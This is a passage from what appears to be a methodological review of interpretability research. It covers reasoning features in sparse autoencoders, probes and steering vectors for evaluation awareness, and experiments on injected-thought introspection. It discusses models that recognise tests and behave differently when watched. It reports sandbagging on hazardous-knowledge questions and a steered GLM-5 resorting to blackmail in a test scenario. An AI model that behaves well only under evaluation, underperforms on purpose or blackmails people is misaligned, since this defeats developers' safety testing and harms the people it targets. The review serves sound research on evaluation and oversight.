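| Ordinary text with cue words | Fires | Silent | Fires, perhaps less |
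| Ordinary text without cue words | Silent | Silent | Silent |

The inserted tokens test the third row. The second row distinguishes a word detector from a feature that responds to both words and reasoning, but Ma and colleagues paraphrased reasoning only for features that the inserted tokens had failed to activate. Words can raise the activation of the roughly three quarters of features that were token-sensitive, but we don't know whether reasoning would do so without them.

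Results from one layer of Gemma-3-12B suggest that content sometimes matters. Inserting tokens raised the features' average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 they reached on real reasoning, but a few very active features dominate that average. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning.

The experiments therefore refute the claim that a large difference in a feature's activation between reasoning and other text is enough to identify it as a reasoning feature. In the many cases where the inserted words had a large effect, the experiments also refute the stronger claim that the feature responds only to reasoning. But they only weaken the claim that SAEs contain reasoning features. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features selected by such comparisons and allow that many features together may carry the information.

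### Responses and later work

Galichin and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. Ma and colleagues tested the Galichin SAE and found that 59 to 77% of its candidate features were token-sensitive. But they ranked features by Cohen's d instead of ReasonScore, so the 100 they tested may include few of the original 46. Still, ReasonScore chooses features by their activity around ten words, so it seems unlikely to avoid token-sensitive features.

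The insertion test doesn't apply directly to Venhoff's steering vectors, which are a different kind of object. Ward and colleagues, who included Venhoff, had already considered whether a backtracking vector might work just by making "wait" more likely. They computed one from the base model's activations several tokens before backtracking began. It made the reasoning model backtrack without directly raising the scores for "wait" or "but". However, the vector was active in many other places and didn't track backtracking well when they used it as a probe, so a vector can evidently cause a behavior without being a good detector for it.

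Later work has moved from single tokens to longer text. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) averaged activations over whole sentences and trained very small SAEs, settling on 5 to 15 features per model. They learned a steering vector for each category and used the reasoning model's activations to decide when to apply it to the base model. This recovered about 76% of the difference in accuracy between base models and reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for models trained to imitate another model's reasoning. The categories are therefore useful for some models, but a category could be useful even if its feature mostly recognized typical wording.

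Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested wording directly in *Beyond Token Scale*. They point out that a passage can backtrack without the word "wait" ("The route is blocked; let's return and try another") or use the word without backtracking ("Please wait by the entrance"). They trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and compared them with two ordinary kinds of SAE that process one token at a time.

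After Wang and colleagues removed the cue words from reasoning, the best passage-level SAE still found 66% of the backtracking, while both token-level SAEs found less than 5%. This corresponds to the second row of the table, on a different model. The token-level features behaved much more like word detectors than like features for both the words and the backtracking. The result also suggests that the model's activations contain information about backtracking beyond the usual words, and that ordinary SAEs mostly fail to isolate it.

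## Probes for evaluation awareness: separating the test from its format

Developers test a model for dangerous behavior before they release it, and the results are useful only if the model would behave the same way in ordinary use. A model that recognized tests might behave well during them and worse afterwards. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

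The simplest way to check whether a model recognizes a test is to ask it. But the question itself suggests a test, as Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, and a model could notice a test without mentioning it. Several groups therefore looked for a signal in the activations, and they claim that models internally represent the difference between a test and real use. But as with truth probes, text from tests and text from real use differ in many other ways.

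### The original claims

Nguyen and colleagues studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built their preferred probe from questions such as whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated, each written once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The probe's direction was the average activation for one answer minus the average for the other. They scored a new prompt by averaging how far each token's activation pointed in this direction.

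Nguyen and colleagues tested the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labeled as tests and half as deployment (ordinary use). The probe had an AUROC of 0.816. Simple rules based on the prompt's length or its number of special characters scored 0.584 and 0.598, and a random direction scored 0.517. They concluded that the probe had learned something meaningful about evaluation. They then applied it to four sets of prompts for studying deception, where the share it classified as test-like ranged from 37% to 100%.

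The probe's results already included a warning sign. It often classified real users' questions as tests, such as when they asked which values in a list were the least common. These questions looked like problems from a math benchmark, a standard set of test questions.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used the same question pairs and the same 400 prompts on 15 models from four families, with 270 million to 70 billion weights. They gave each model the score of its best layer:

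score = maximum over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|

The score ignores the sign, so a probe that ranks every prompt backward gets a perfect score. Chaudhary and colleagues found that the score rose with model size, roughly following a power law, and suggested that this could help forecast deceptive behavior in larger models. But the score is weak evidence about deception, since a model could recognize tests without deceiving anyone.

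Chaudhary and colleagues left Alibaba's Qwen models out of their main analysis. Qwen scores did not rise with size, which they thought might be because the models had seen benchmark questions in training. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included Qwen. The best AUROC in the Qwen 2.5 family rose from 0.711 to 0.792 between the smallest model and the third smallest, fell to 0.690, and then partly recovered. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the best AUROC fell steadily with size, from 0.756 to 0.586. Two checks found no sign of memorized test questions.

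### Crossing purpose with format

Benchmark questions often have numbered options or a fixed layout, and people talking to a chatbot rarely write that way. A probe could therefore separate tests from conversations by format alone. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this by assembling four kinds of prompt:

- **Benchmark tests:** questions from three standard benchmarks covering general knowledge, science and math.
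- **Conversational tests:** the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations.
- **Real requests:** the first messages of people's conversations with ChatGPT.
- **Rewritten requests:** real requests that a language model, DeepSeek-V3, had turned into benchmark questions, for example by adding four answer options.

Devbunova first trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the usual way, using only benchmark tests and real requests. The real requests had been much shorter than the tests, so she chose a sample of them that nearly matched the tests in length. She then trained a second probe on all four kinds of prompts. The table shows how many prompts each probe labeled "evaluation" at layer 24. Other layers gave similar results.

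| Training data | Benchmark tests | Conversational tests | Real requests | Rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests and real requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe followed the format completely. It labeled nearly all the rewritten requests as tests and none of the conversational tests.

Tone had almost no effect. When DeepSeek made real requests sound academic and impersonal but left them free-form, the probe still labeled about 0% of them as tests. The 94.5% also did not come from answers that DeepSeek had accidentally written into the questions, because the probe had labeled only 55 to 70% of the rewritten requests as tests before Devbunova removed those answers.

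This shows that a probe's high accuracy on benchmarks and chats is not enough to establish evaluation awareness. It is less direct evidence about Nguyen's preferred probe, whose training pairs shared the same question and differed only in the answer. That probe could not have learned benchmark format from the differences within these pairs, but format could still have affected its score on the test prompts.

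The labels are also debatable. Someone who saw a question with four options and no explanation would reasonably guess that it came from a test, since the text may not reveal that it started as a real request. A model that was very good at recognizing tests might therefore make the same "mistake" as the probe. Similarly, the first line of a conversation may contain no clue that it came from a benchmark. The experiment shows that the probe can't separate purpose from format, but it doesn't show whether the model can.

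### What the second probe may have learned

The probe trained on all four kinds of prompt mislabeled only 7.2% of rewritten requests. Devbunova took this as evidence that a probe can learn to detect a prompt's purpose once format no longer predicts the label.

But the probe might have learned to recognize the datasets. She trained it on 80% of the prompts and tested it on the other 20%, which came from the same sources. All the conversational tests came from MuTual, and DeepSeek had produced all the rewritten requests. A probe that recognized MuTual's dialogue and DeepSeek's style could do very well without any information about a prompt's purpose. Length could also help, because the MuTual lines were shorter than the other prompts and she had not adjusted for this.

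The perfect score on conversational tests makes this explanation more likely, because a single line of dialogue contains little evidence that it is part of a test but may well reveal which dataset it came from.

Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which researchers use to test whether models refuse harmful requests. Neither probe labeled any of them as an evaluation. A probe that had learned to detect evaluation in general should probably have flagged a few, even though the prompts resemble requests from malicious users and a model might not recognize them as tests.

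A better test would leave whole datasets out of training. The probe would then have to label an unseen conversational benchmark as an evaluation, and label real users' questions as ordinary use even when they were copied from worksheets. Until someone does this, the 7.2% is weak evidence for a signal that is independent of format.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used Devbunova's prompts to test what models say rather than what probes find. Across 32 model runs, the best AUROC was 0.622. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct had scored 0.676 at telling test transcripts from real conversations, but only 0.508 on these prompts, about the same as guessing. Its answers mostly followed the format too.

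The same researchers also had a language model reword prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset. Gemma's accuracy at identifying tests fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, while a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. Nayan and colleagues concluded that the rewording had affected the model's answers but not its internal representation. The original prompts differ from one another in much more than purpose, so this result is not good evidence for that conclusion.

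### Word counts on the same prompts

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier on the 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset that Nguyen, Chaudhary and Manek had used for their scores. The classifier used only word counts, with no access to activations, and had an AUROC of 0.993 on prompts it had not trained on.

The tests were mostly artificial multiple-choice questions, while the ordinary-use prompts were real requests, and the most useful words for telling them apart reflected this difference. "Choice", "choices" and "would" pointed to a test, while "write", "message" and "me" pointed to ordinary use. Length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.595, so Nguyen's length control could not have revealed the problem.

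Noël points out that the comparison between words and activations is uneven, because the word classifier was trained on labeled prompts from this dataset, while Nguyen's probe came from a separate set of questions. The result shows that a probe could score well by responding to almost any difference between multiple-choice questions and requests, though it doesn't show that the probes were counting words. It also makes the 0.98 on reworded prompts much less impressive, because rewording can leave the topic and many of the words intact.

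The scoring rule adds to the problem because choosing the best layer and ignoring the sign gives every direction many chances to score well. To measure this effect, Noël adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks by randomly swapping which answer in each of Manek's question pairs counted as "evaluation". The resulting directions should carry no information about evaluation, yet on four Qwen models they reached 70 to 116% of the published scores, depending on the model and the prompt format. With one format, only one model's published score was clearly above this baseline, and with the other format, the scores of two other models were. Manek's published code contained both formats but did not record which one had produced the results.

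Nguyen and colleagues also compared their probe with a random direction, but they tested the random direction at only one layer. They chose their probe as the best from 80 layers, which gave it a large advantage.

### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Noël's main experiment changed only the text that told the model what situation it was in. He wrote six introductions that announced an evaluation and six that announced ordinary use, then paired each of the first six with each of the second, for 36 pairs. Every introduction came before the same tasks. He computed a direction from each pair and scored it on the usual 400 prompts.

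The table gives scores for four Qwen2.5 models, where 0 is chance and 0.5 is perfect. The three rows differ only in the introduction for ordinary use; the evaluation introduction always said that human supervisors were watching the session.

| Introduction for ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
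| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would conclude that larger models are more aware of tests if they used the first introduction, and less aware if they used the third. Across all 36 pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94; 21 were positive and 15 were negative.

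A correlation across four models is very noisy, so these differences could have been chance. To check, Noël split the 400 prompts in half and calculated each pair's trend on each half. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a standard correction for using half the data. The trends therefore depended mostly on the wording of the introductions rather than the choice of test prompts.

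He also compared the directions and found that two from the same introductions but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (where 1 means the same direction). Directions from different introductions averaged only 0.37. If the method had isolated one concept of being tested, rewording the introduction should have changed the direction much less.

Noël repeated the experiment on two more model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2. In both, the correlation between score and model size was positive for some pairs of introductions and negative for others, but the trend was positive for 67% of pairs in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2. The score may really tend to rise with size in some families, even if a single pair of introductions can't establish it.

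He argues that his introductions were not unusually varied, because the trends that Chaudhary and Manek published both fell within his range. This is a weak defense, since a range from −0.99 to +0.94 would include almost any result. Better evidence is that every introduction reasonably describes a test or ordinary use, and the published method gives no reason to prefer one.

The result also offers another explanation for the unusually high scores of small Qwen models, which Chaudhary and colleagues had excluded, suspecting that the models had trained on benchmark questions. If that were the cause, the small models should outscore the large ones whatever the introduction, but in Noël's experiment they did so with exactly half of the pairs.

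None of this refutes the upward trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported in other families. When Noël corrected their scores for the choice of the best layer, the correlation with model size fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. He could not run the stronger check with swapped labels on their 15 models.

### Why more test items can't fix the score

Suppose several critics score several restaurants. The scores vary because some restaurants are better, some critics are more generous, some meals go wrong, and critics have different tastes, so one prefers the first restaurant and another the second. If differences in taste are the main reason, a hundred more meals with the same critic will only measure that critic's taste more precisely, and finding out which restaurant is generally better will require more critics.

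Noël's experiment used a variance decomposition to estimate how much the models, the pairs of introductions and the test prompts each contributed to differences in the scores. Among the four Qwen2.5 models, differences between the models themselves accounted for only 0.8% of the variance. Most of the rest came from the models responding differently to different introductions.

The reliability of a comparison between models is the share of the variation in their scores that reflects lasting differences between them:

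reliability = M / (M + F/k + I/n + R/kn)

- M is the variance between models.
- F is the variance from models responding differently to the introductions, and k is the number of pairs of introductions.
- I is the variance from models responding differently to the test items, and n is the number of samples of items.
- R is the remaining variance.

An introduction that raised every model's score equally would not change their order, so the formula leaves that source out.

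Adding test items reduces I/n and R/kn but leaves F/k unchanged. With one pair of introductions and one sample of items, the reliability was 0.018, and it would rise only to 0.021 with infinitely many items. With infinitely many introductions and the number of items in Noël's experiment, it would rise to 0.541. This is still below 0.80, a common minimum, because the true average differences between the four models were so small.

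Noël estimates that about nine pairs would be enough if models differed as much as the published scores suggest. For OLMo-2, he calculated ten from the differences he measured.

The 0.8% figure is his most extreme result. Models accounted for 3.2% of the variance in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2, and each estimate is based on only four to six models. In all three families, though, the introductions affected the comparison between models more than the test items did. This undermines ranking models by a single probe direction, but it doesn't show that models have no representation of being tested. A model might represent supervision, grading and artificial scenarios separately, and each introduction might elicit a different mixture of them.

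### Closely matched prompts

One way to remove format from the training data is to write pairs that differ only in what they say about the situation. Heidari and colleagues used 16 such pairs from an earlier experiment. In one pair, one version said "You are talking to a real user" and the other said "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They used the pairs to find a direction in each of six models with 7 to 49 billion weights.

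Heidari and colleagues then used these directions to separate real conversations from questions in MASK, a benchmark for honesty. The best layer in every model had an AUROC above 0.7, and random directions did not explain the result. They thought the directions were unlikely to depend mainly on surface features, because the pairs had the same style and content.

This addresses the confound in the training pairs but not the one in the test. The researchers acknowledge that conversations and MASK questions differ in topic, style and length, and a direction derived from unconfounded pairs can still separate the two groups by those differences. Noël's introductions also came before identical tasks, yet the directions still varied greatly.

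If the probe measured evaluation awareness, it should help predict when a model's responses mention being tested. Heidari and colleagues used another language model to judge this on 1,000 MASK questions. The correlation between the probe's score and the judge's stayed below 0.19 in every model and layer. In four of the six models, it was lower than the best correlation from random directions. This weakens the claim but doesn't refute it, because the responses rarely mentioned a test, which makes a strong correlation hard to find.

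The pairs also need explicit descriptions of the situation, which real tests usually lack. In a comment on *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a reader proposed making pairs by turning real requests into very similar artificial ones. This would be a much better control, because a direction from such pairs could not depend on words like "evaluator". Hua, who studies evaluation awareness, liked the idea but guessed that current open-weight models could not yet detect such subtle differences.

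### Steering and the choice of control

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers steer the model toward "deployment" and check whether it behaves differently. As with the reasoning features, they need to compare the result with the effect of steering in other directions.

Nguyen and colleagues told a model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their probe recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. Some SAE features related to deception or testing recovered up to 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons, included as an unrelated control, recovered about 22%. The probe direction evidently had little to do with why the model was underperforming, and even the effect of the better features may not have been specific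 to evaluation.

Nayan and colleagues had more success steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers at once. This changed how well the model recognized tests and moved its rate of compliance with harmful requests up or down by 7.5 percentage points. Random vectors of the same size had neither effect, so the direction of the steering vectors mattered.

It is less clear that the direction represented "test". Steering toward evaluation made the model comply with more harmful requests. But when the researchers told 35 models that a grader would assess the response, average compliance fell by 4.8 points. Llama may differ from the average, but if the vector had made it treat the prompt as a test, the two methods should have had similar effects.

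Other researchers have trained models to behave differently in tests, so that the researchers know the right answer in advance. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, taught a model to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to its Python code only during evaluations. Steering could make the model write code during evaluations as it would in ordinary use. This is a positive control for using steering to suppress a response to tests.

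Steering may still leave much of the response in place. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a trained model produced a telltale marker on 98.2% of benchmark questions. Steering along one direction reduced this to 76.0%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Steering the other way raised its rate in ordinary conversations from 4.4% to 23.6%. For each way of steering, the researchers tried 33 combinations of layers and strength, then kept the one with the largest effect among those that lowered accuracy by no more than 5 points. A fair comparison with a random direction would require the same search for that direction.

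Anthropic has used steering in its safety assessments since 2025. According to Hua, suppressing evaluation awareness sometimes made Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more often but had little effect on Claude Opus 4.5's behavior. Anthropic included evaluation awareness again in its 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, then tried that assessment's method on an open model, GLM-5. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, reports that the team made a control vector from two sentences unrelated to evaluation, one putting a book on the top shelf and the other putting it on the bottom shelf. In a scenario where the model could blackmail someone, the book vector changed its behavior about as much as the evaluation vector did. The model usually resorted to blackmail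 when steered toward the bottom shelf, but when steered toward the top shelf it said that it was in a test and refrained.

This is a stricter control than a random vector. Most random directions probably have little to do with anything the model computes, while the difference between two real sentences follows directions the model uses. That could explain why random vectors did nothing in Nayan's experiment and the book vector had such a large effect here, though the models and tasks also differed. The UK team still thought that Anthropic's experiments were probably detecting a real response to tests. But misbehavior after steering toward "deployment" is good evidence that the model had been responding to the test only if steering with unrelated sentence pairs, at the same layers and strength, has a much smaller effect.

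Changing the prompt may be a simpler way to study the same question. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, reports that models' awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was and disappeared when the researchers removed instructions about the models' own thinking from the system prompt.

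## Detecting injected thoughts: asking the altered model unrelated questions

If a model could accurately report its internal states, people could ask it about them instead of building probes. Models readily describe their own thinking, but they are trained on text in which people do the same, so a convincing description is no evidence that it matches anything inside the model.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released October 2025) tested whether models report a known state that has been put into them. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, steered several Claude models with a vector for a concept such as "bread" and asked whether they noticed an "injected thought". He concluded that the models have some functional awareness of their own internal states, though a very unreliable one. This is a mechanistic claim that the model says "yes" because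 something in it has registered the change to its activations.

### The concept-injection experiment

The main version works like this:

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread" and record its activations just before it answers. Subtract the average activations for other words. The result is the vector for bread.
2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its mind and will do so in half of the trials.
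3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. In the injection trials, add the vector from just before the question until the end of the answer.

Lindsey tested 50 words. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed detection before using the word. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one.

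Most injections failed. Sometimes the model denied detecting an injected thought but mentioned the concept anyway, as in "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Lindsey set four criteria for introspective awareness:

- **Accuracy:** the model's description of its state is true.
- **Grounding:** the description would change if the state changed.
- **Internality:** the model didn't work out its state by reading its own earlier output.
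- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registered a fact about its state before reporting it, instead of just turning the state into words.

The last criterion is the hardest to test, and Lindsey did not claim to have shown it directly. Suppose we steer a model toward "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then say "love" because the steering has made that word likely. The model could do this without recognizing anything. A yes/no question is better because a vector for "love" has no obvious connection to the word "yes", but the experiment works only if steering doesn't make "yes" more likely for some other reason.

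### Lindsey's own controls

Lindsey tested for this by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers "no". The model did not answer "yes" more often. Its answers became incoherent at high injection strengths, but not at the strength used in the main experiment.

Another possibility was that the vector made the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought about bread was the easiest way to do so. So Lindsey changed the question to let the model talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

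Random vectors had no effect until they were as large as a concept vector at four times the usual strength, and even then Opus 4.1 reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. This suggests that the model doesn't respond to just any disturbance. But *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that vectors of the same size can disrupt the model's processing by different amounts, so concept vectors may simply be more disruptive.

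### "Do you believe that 1+1=3?"

*Introspection or confusion?* (Godet, 2025) repeated the experiment on Mistral Small, an open model with 22 billion weights, and on smaller Qwen and Llama models. The vector was the difference between a model's activations on "HI! HOW ARE YOU?" and on the same greeting in ordinary letters. Without steering, the models always denied detecting a thought, but with enough steering they sometimes answered "yes".

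Godet then kept the steering and asked, "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" The models sometimes said "yes" to that too.

Godet measured the logit difference, the model's raw score for "yes" minus its raw score for "no", instead of counting answers. As the steering got stronger, the difference rose in almost the same way for both questions. It also followed the same pattern for both when Godet moved the injection from layer to layer. Steering therefore seems to have made these models less sure of "no" whatever the question was.

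At injection strengths around 6 on Godet's scale, Mistral said "yes" to the question about thoughts and "no" to the one about arithmetic. Anyone who looked only at those answers would have concluded that the model had passed the control. Godet wrote that Anthropic had not presented its control data. Lindsey's paper does include a chart of them, but it shows how often the model said "yes", a measure that can miss this effect.

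### Why answer rates can hide a shift

If we ignore all answers except "yes" and "no", the probability of "yes" depends only on the logit difference, d:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The curve is nearly flat when d is far from zero and steep when d is close to it. The same shift can therefore be invisible for one question and decisive for another. Here is what adding 2 does from three starting points:

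| Logit difference before | "Yes" before | Logit difference after | "Yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.005% | −8 | 0.03% |
| −4 | 1.8% | −2 | 12% |
| −1 | 27% | +1 | 73% |

A model is usually very sure that 1+1 isn't 3, so its log-odds of answering "yes" to that question may start near −10. After a shift of +2, we would still expect only one "yes" in about 3,000 answers, and a control with 100 trials would almost certainly produce none. A question about injected thoughts is stranger, and a model may be less sure of its answer. If its log-odds start near −1, the same shift makes it say "yes" most of the time.

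This could matter for one of Lindsey's results on Claude. He also asked Opus 4.1, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment. It said "yes" 20% of the time normally and 42% of the time with an injection, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. Going from 20% to 42% takes a shift of about 1.1 in log-odds. On a question that started at log-odds of −10, the same shift would raise "yes" from 0.005% to 0.014%, which is too small a change for Lindsey's control to have detected. The control therefore doesn't rule out a general shift of that size, though Claude may really have noticed something unusual.

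Logit differences solve the sensitivity problem, but they don't make all questions comparable. The best control is an unrelated question that has about the same logit difference before the injection as the question about injected thoughts.

### Fourteen open models

Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy?*, ran a larger version of this comparison. It covered 14 open models from five families, with 50 concepts, seven layers and five strengths. For each question, the shift is the logit difference with the injection minus the logit difference without it. The score for introspection is

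score = shift on the detection question − average shift on factual questions

An injected thought about oceans is irrelevant to the question "Is the Earth flat?", so a model that detects injections should have a clearly positive score. The mean score was +0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.138 to +0.163.

The scores behind that average vary widely. One Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights scored +4.14 and a Llama model with 3 billion scored +3.27, while OLMo-7B scored −2.79 and Qwen-32B scored −2.83. With scores that far apart, an interval for the average model would have to extend at least 1 in each direction. The published interval must treat the many separate injections as the sample, so it is weak evidence about models in general. The mean doesn't show that no model can detect injections, or even that most can't.

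Sridharan found that injections moved the logit difference toward zero, and moved it furthest on questions where the model had been most confident. This looks more like a loss of confidence in any answer than a bias toward "yes".

If this is right, the score has its own confound, the questions' starting logit differences. Suppose an injection shrinks every logit difference by a fifth. A factual question that starts at −10 moves to −8, a shift of +2. A detection question that starts at −3 moves to −2.4, a shift of +0.6. The score is 0.6 − 2 = −1.4, even though the injection shrank both by the same proportion. If the starting points were swapped, the score would be +1.4. The score can therefore be large in either direction without any detection, and a model that does detect injections could still get a negative score.

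To separate a loss of confidence from a bias toward "yes", Sridharan reversed the questions so that the normal answer was "yes". The three explanations predict these shifts:

| Question | Bias toward "yes" | Loss of confidence | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did you detect an injected thought? | Toward "yes" | Toward "yes" | Toward "yes" |
| Is the Earth flat? | Toward "yes" | Toward "yes" | None |
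| Was this a control trial? | Toward "yes" | Toward "no" | Toward "no" |
| Is the Earth round? | Toward "yes" | Toward "no" | None |

In several models, injections pushed answers to "Is the Earth round?" toward "no", which a bias toward "yes" can't explain. Qwen-235B also became less likely to say that it was in a control trial. This could have been mistaken for detection if answers to the factual questions hadn't shifted the same way.

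Other models behaved differently. Gemma-1B moved toward "yes" on both kinds of reversed question, as a bias toward "yes" predicts. Qwen-14B fit none of the three columns, because it lost confidence in facts but became more likely to say nothing had been injected. The pattern was much clearer when Sridharan pooled the models and plotted every question by its starting difference, which showed that large differences shrank whether they were positive or negative.

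### Asking about the wrong concept

To count as a success in Lindsey's work, the model also had to name the right concept, and a loss of confidence doesn't explain how it did. Sridharan attributes this to the steering, which is still on while the model writes. Once the model has said "yes", it has to name something, and the vector for oceans makes "oceans" the likely word. Sridharan calls this concept leakage.

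The mismatch test checks whether a model's "yes" depends on which concept was injected. The prompt asks, "Did you detect an injected thought about oceans?", and the injected concept is either oceans or something very different, such as masquerades. A model that recognized the content should say "yes" much more readily when the two match. None of the 14 models showed a statistically significant difference.

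Sridharan's conclusion that the models fail the criteria of internality and metacognitive representation seems too strong. A person can notice a noise without knowing what made it, and when asked "Did you hear a dog?" might well say "yes" to any noise. The test refutes the claim that these models recognize which concept someone injected, but the models could still detect that something had changed.

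### Removing the steering before the question

In a comment on Sridharan's post, one of the researchers behind another experiment objected that leaving the steering on adds noise to the answer being measured. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then turned the steering off and asked the model about it. The only trace left was in the model's cache, which stores the results of earlier processing for attention to use. They fixed the answers in the first exchange in advance, so the model couldn't infer the injection from anything it had written.

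With a plain prompt, the probability of "yes" went from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a text arguing that models can introspect and explaining how, it went from 0.8% to 39.9%.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used four kinds of control question, with these largest changes in the probability of "yes":

| Question | Example | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Do you detect an injected thought? | 39.1 points |
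| Always no or always yes | Can humans breathe underwater without equipment? | Under 0.2 points |
| No clear answer | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | 8.0 points |
| Confusing | Do snakes have eyelids? | 25.8 points |

The small change on questions with obvious answers is not very informative. Raising the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9% takes a shift of about 4.4 in the logit difference, and the same shift on a question that started at 0.002% would still leave "yes" below 0.2%.

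The pizza question is a better control for a bias toward "yes" because it starts near 50%, where a shift of 4.4 in log-odds would take it to about 99%. It moved by at most 8 percentage points, so the injection wasn't pushing every answer toward "yes". But the pizza question can't rule out a general loss of confidence, which would leave an answer already at 50% unchanged.

The results for the confusing questions are the most troubling. These questions resemble the question about thoughts more than the others do, because the right answer is "no" and the model isn't sure of it. The model's answers to them shifted a lot and, with some prompts, shifted more than its answers to the question about thoughts. The comparison is rough because this group had only four questions.

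A loss of confidence can't explain everything, though, because it could raise the rate of "yes" answers to 50% at most. With the explanatory text, the larger Qwen2.5-72B was 88.6% accurate, averaged over trials with and without an injection. Even if it made no mistakes without an injection, it must have said "yes" at least 77% of the time with one.

The other evidence is that the models could partly identify the injected concept. The researchers listed nine concepts in random order and asked for the number of the injected one. They measured the mutual information between the answers and the injected concepts, which is zero if the two are unrelated and log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits if every answer is right. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits when the answers were read from a layer just before the end of the model. This is about as informative as narrowing nine options to three. The model nearly always identified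 programming and never identified cats or bread.

This rules out pure noise and, since the steering was off, the simplest kind of leakage. It doesn't show that the model recognized an injection. The cache still held traces of programming, and a model asked to pick from a list might choose whatever those traces made prominent. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. They also found that the model identified the injected concept best with a prompt under which it detected injections no better than chance.

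A prompt that wrongly described the intervention as finetuning worked about as well as one that described it correctly. One of the best prompts asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient and included a page of meaningless Latin filler. In Llama-3.3-70B, the text on introspection worsened results, mostly because the model then reported an injection in 97% of the trials without one.

### Cows, hands and apples

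Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen detected 54% of injections and Llama 32%, counting only coherent answers. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

They asked 20 unrelated questions under steering, as Lindsey had, and found that "yes" answers generally rose little, except on questions such as whether Qwen had a special interest in fruits. But the 20 questions were nothing like the original prompt, so they also wrote controls that kept the prompt's references to researchers and to half of the trials but changed what the model had to detect.

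In the most absurd control, they asked Qwen whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Without steering, Qwen always said "no". With steering at the layer where the effect was largest, it said "yes" 12 to 16% of the time, compared with 30 to 60% when asked about thoughts injected into its own mind. In another control, they told Qwen that they might give it the sensation of having hands, and at one setting it claimed to feel them 29% of the time.

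So the wording of the prompt accounts for some of the "yes" answers, which the unrelated questions did not reveal at all. Lederman and Mahowald treat the remaining gap as real introspection. The gap is good evidence for that, but before the injection the model is probably less inclined to answer "yes" to the cow question than to the question about thoughts, so equal shifts toward "yes" would still produce a gap.

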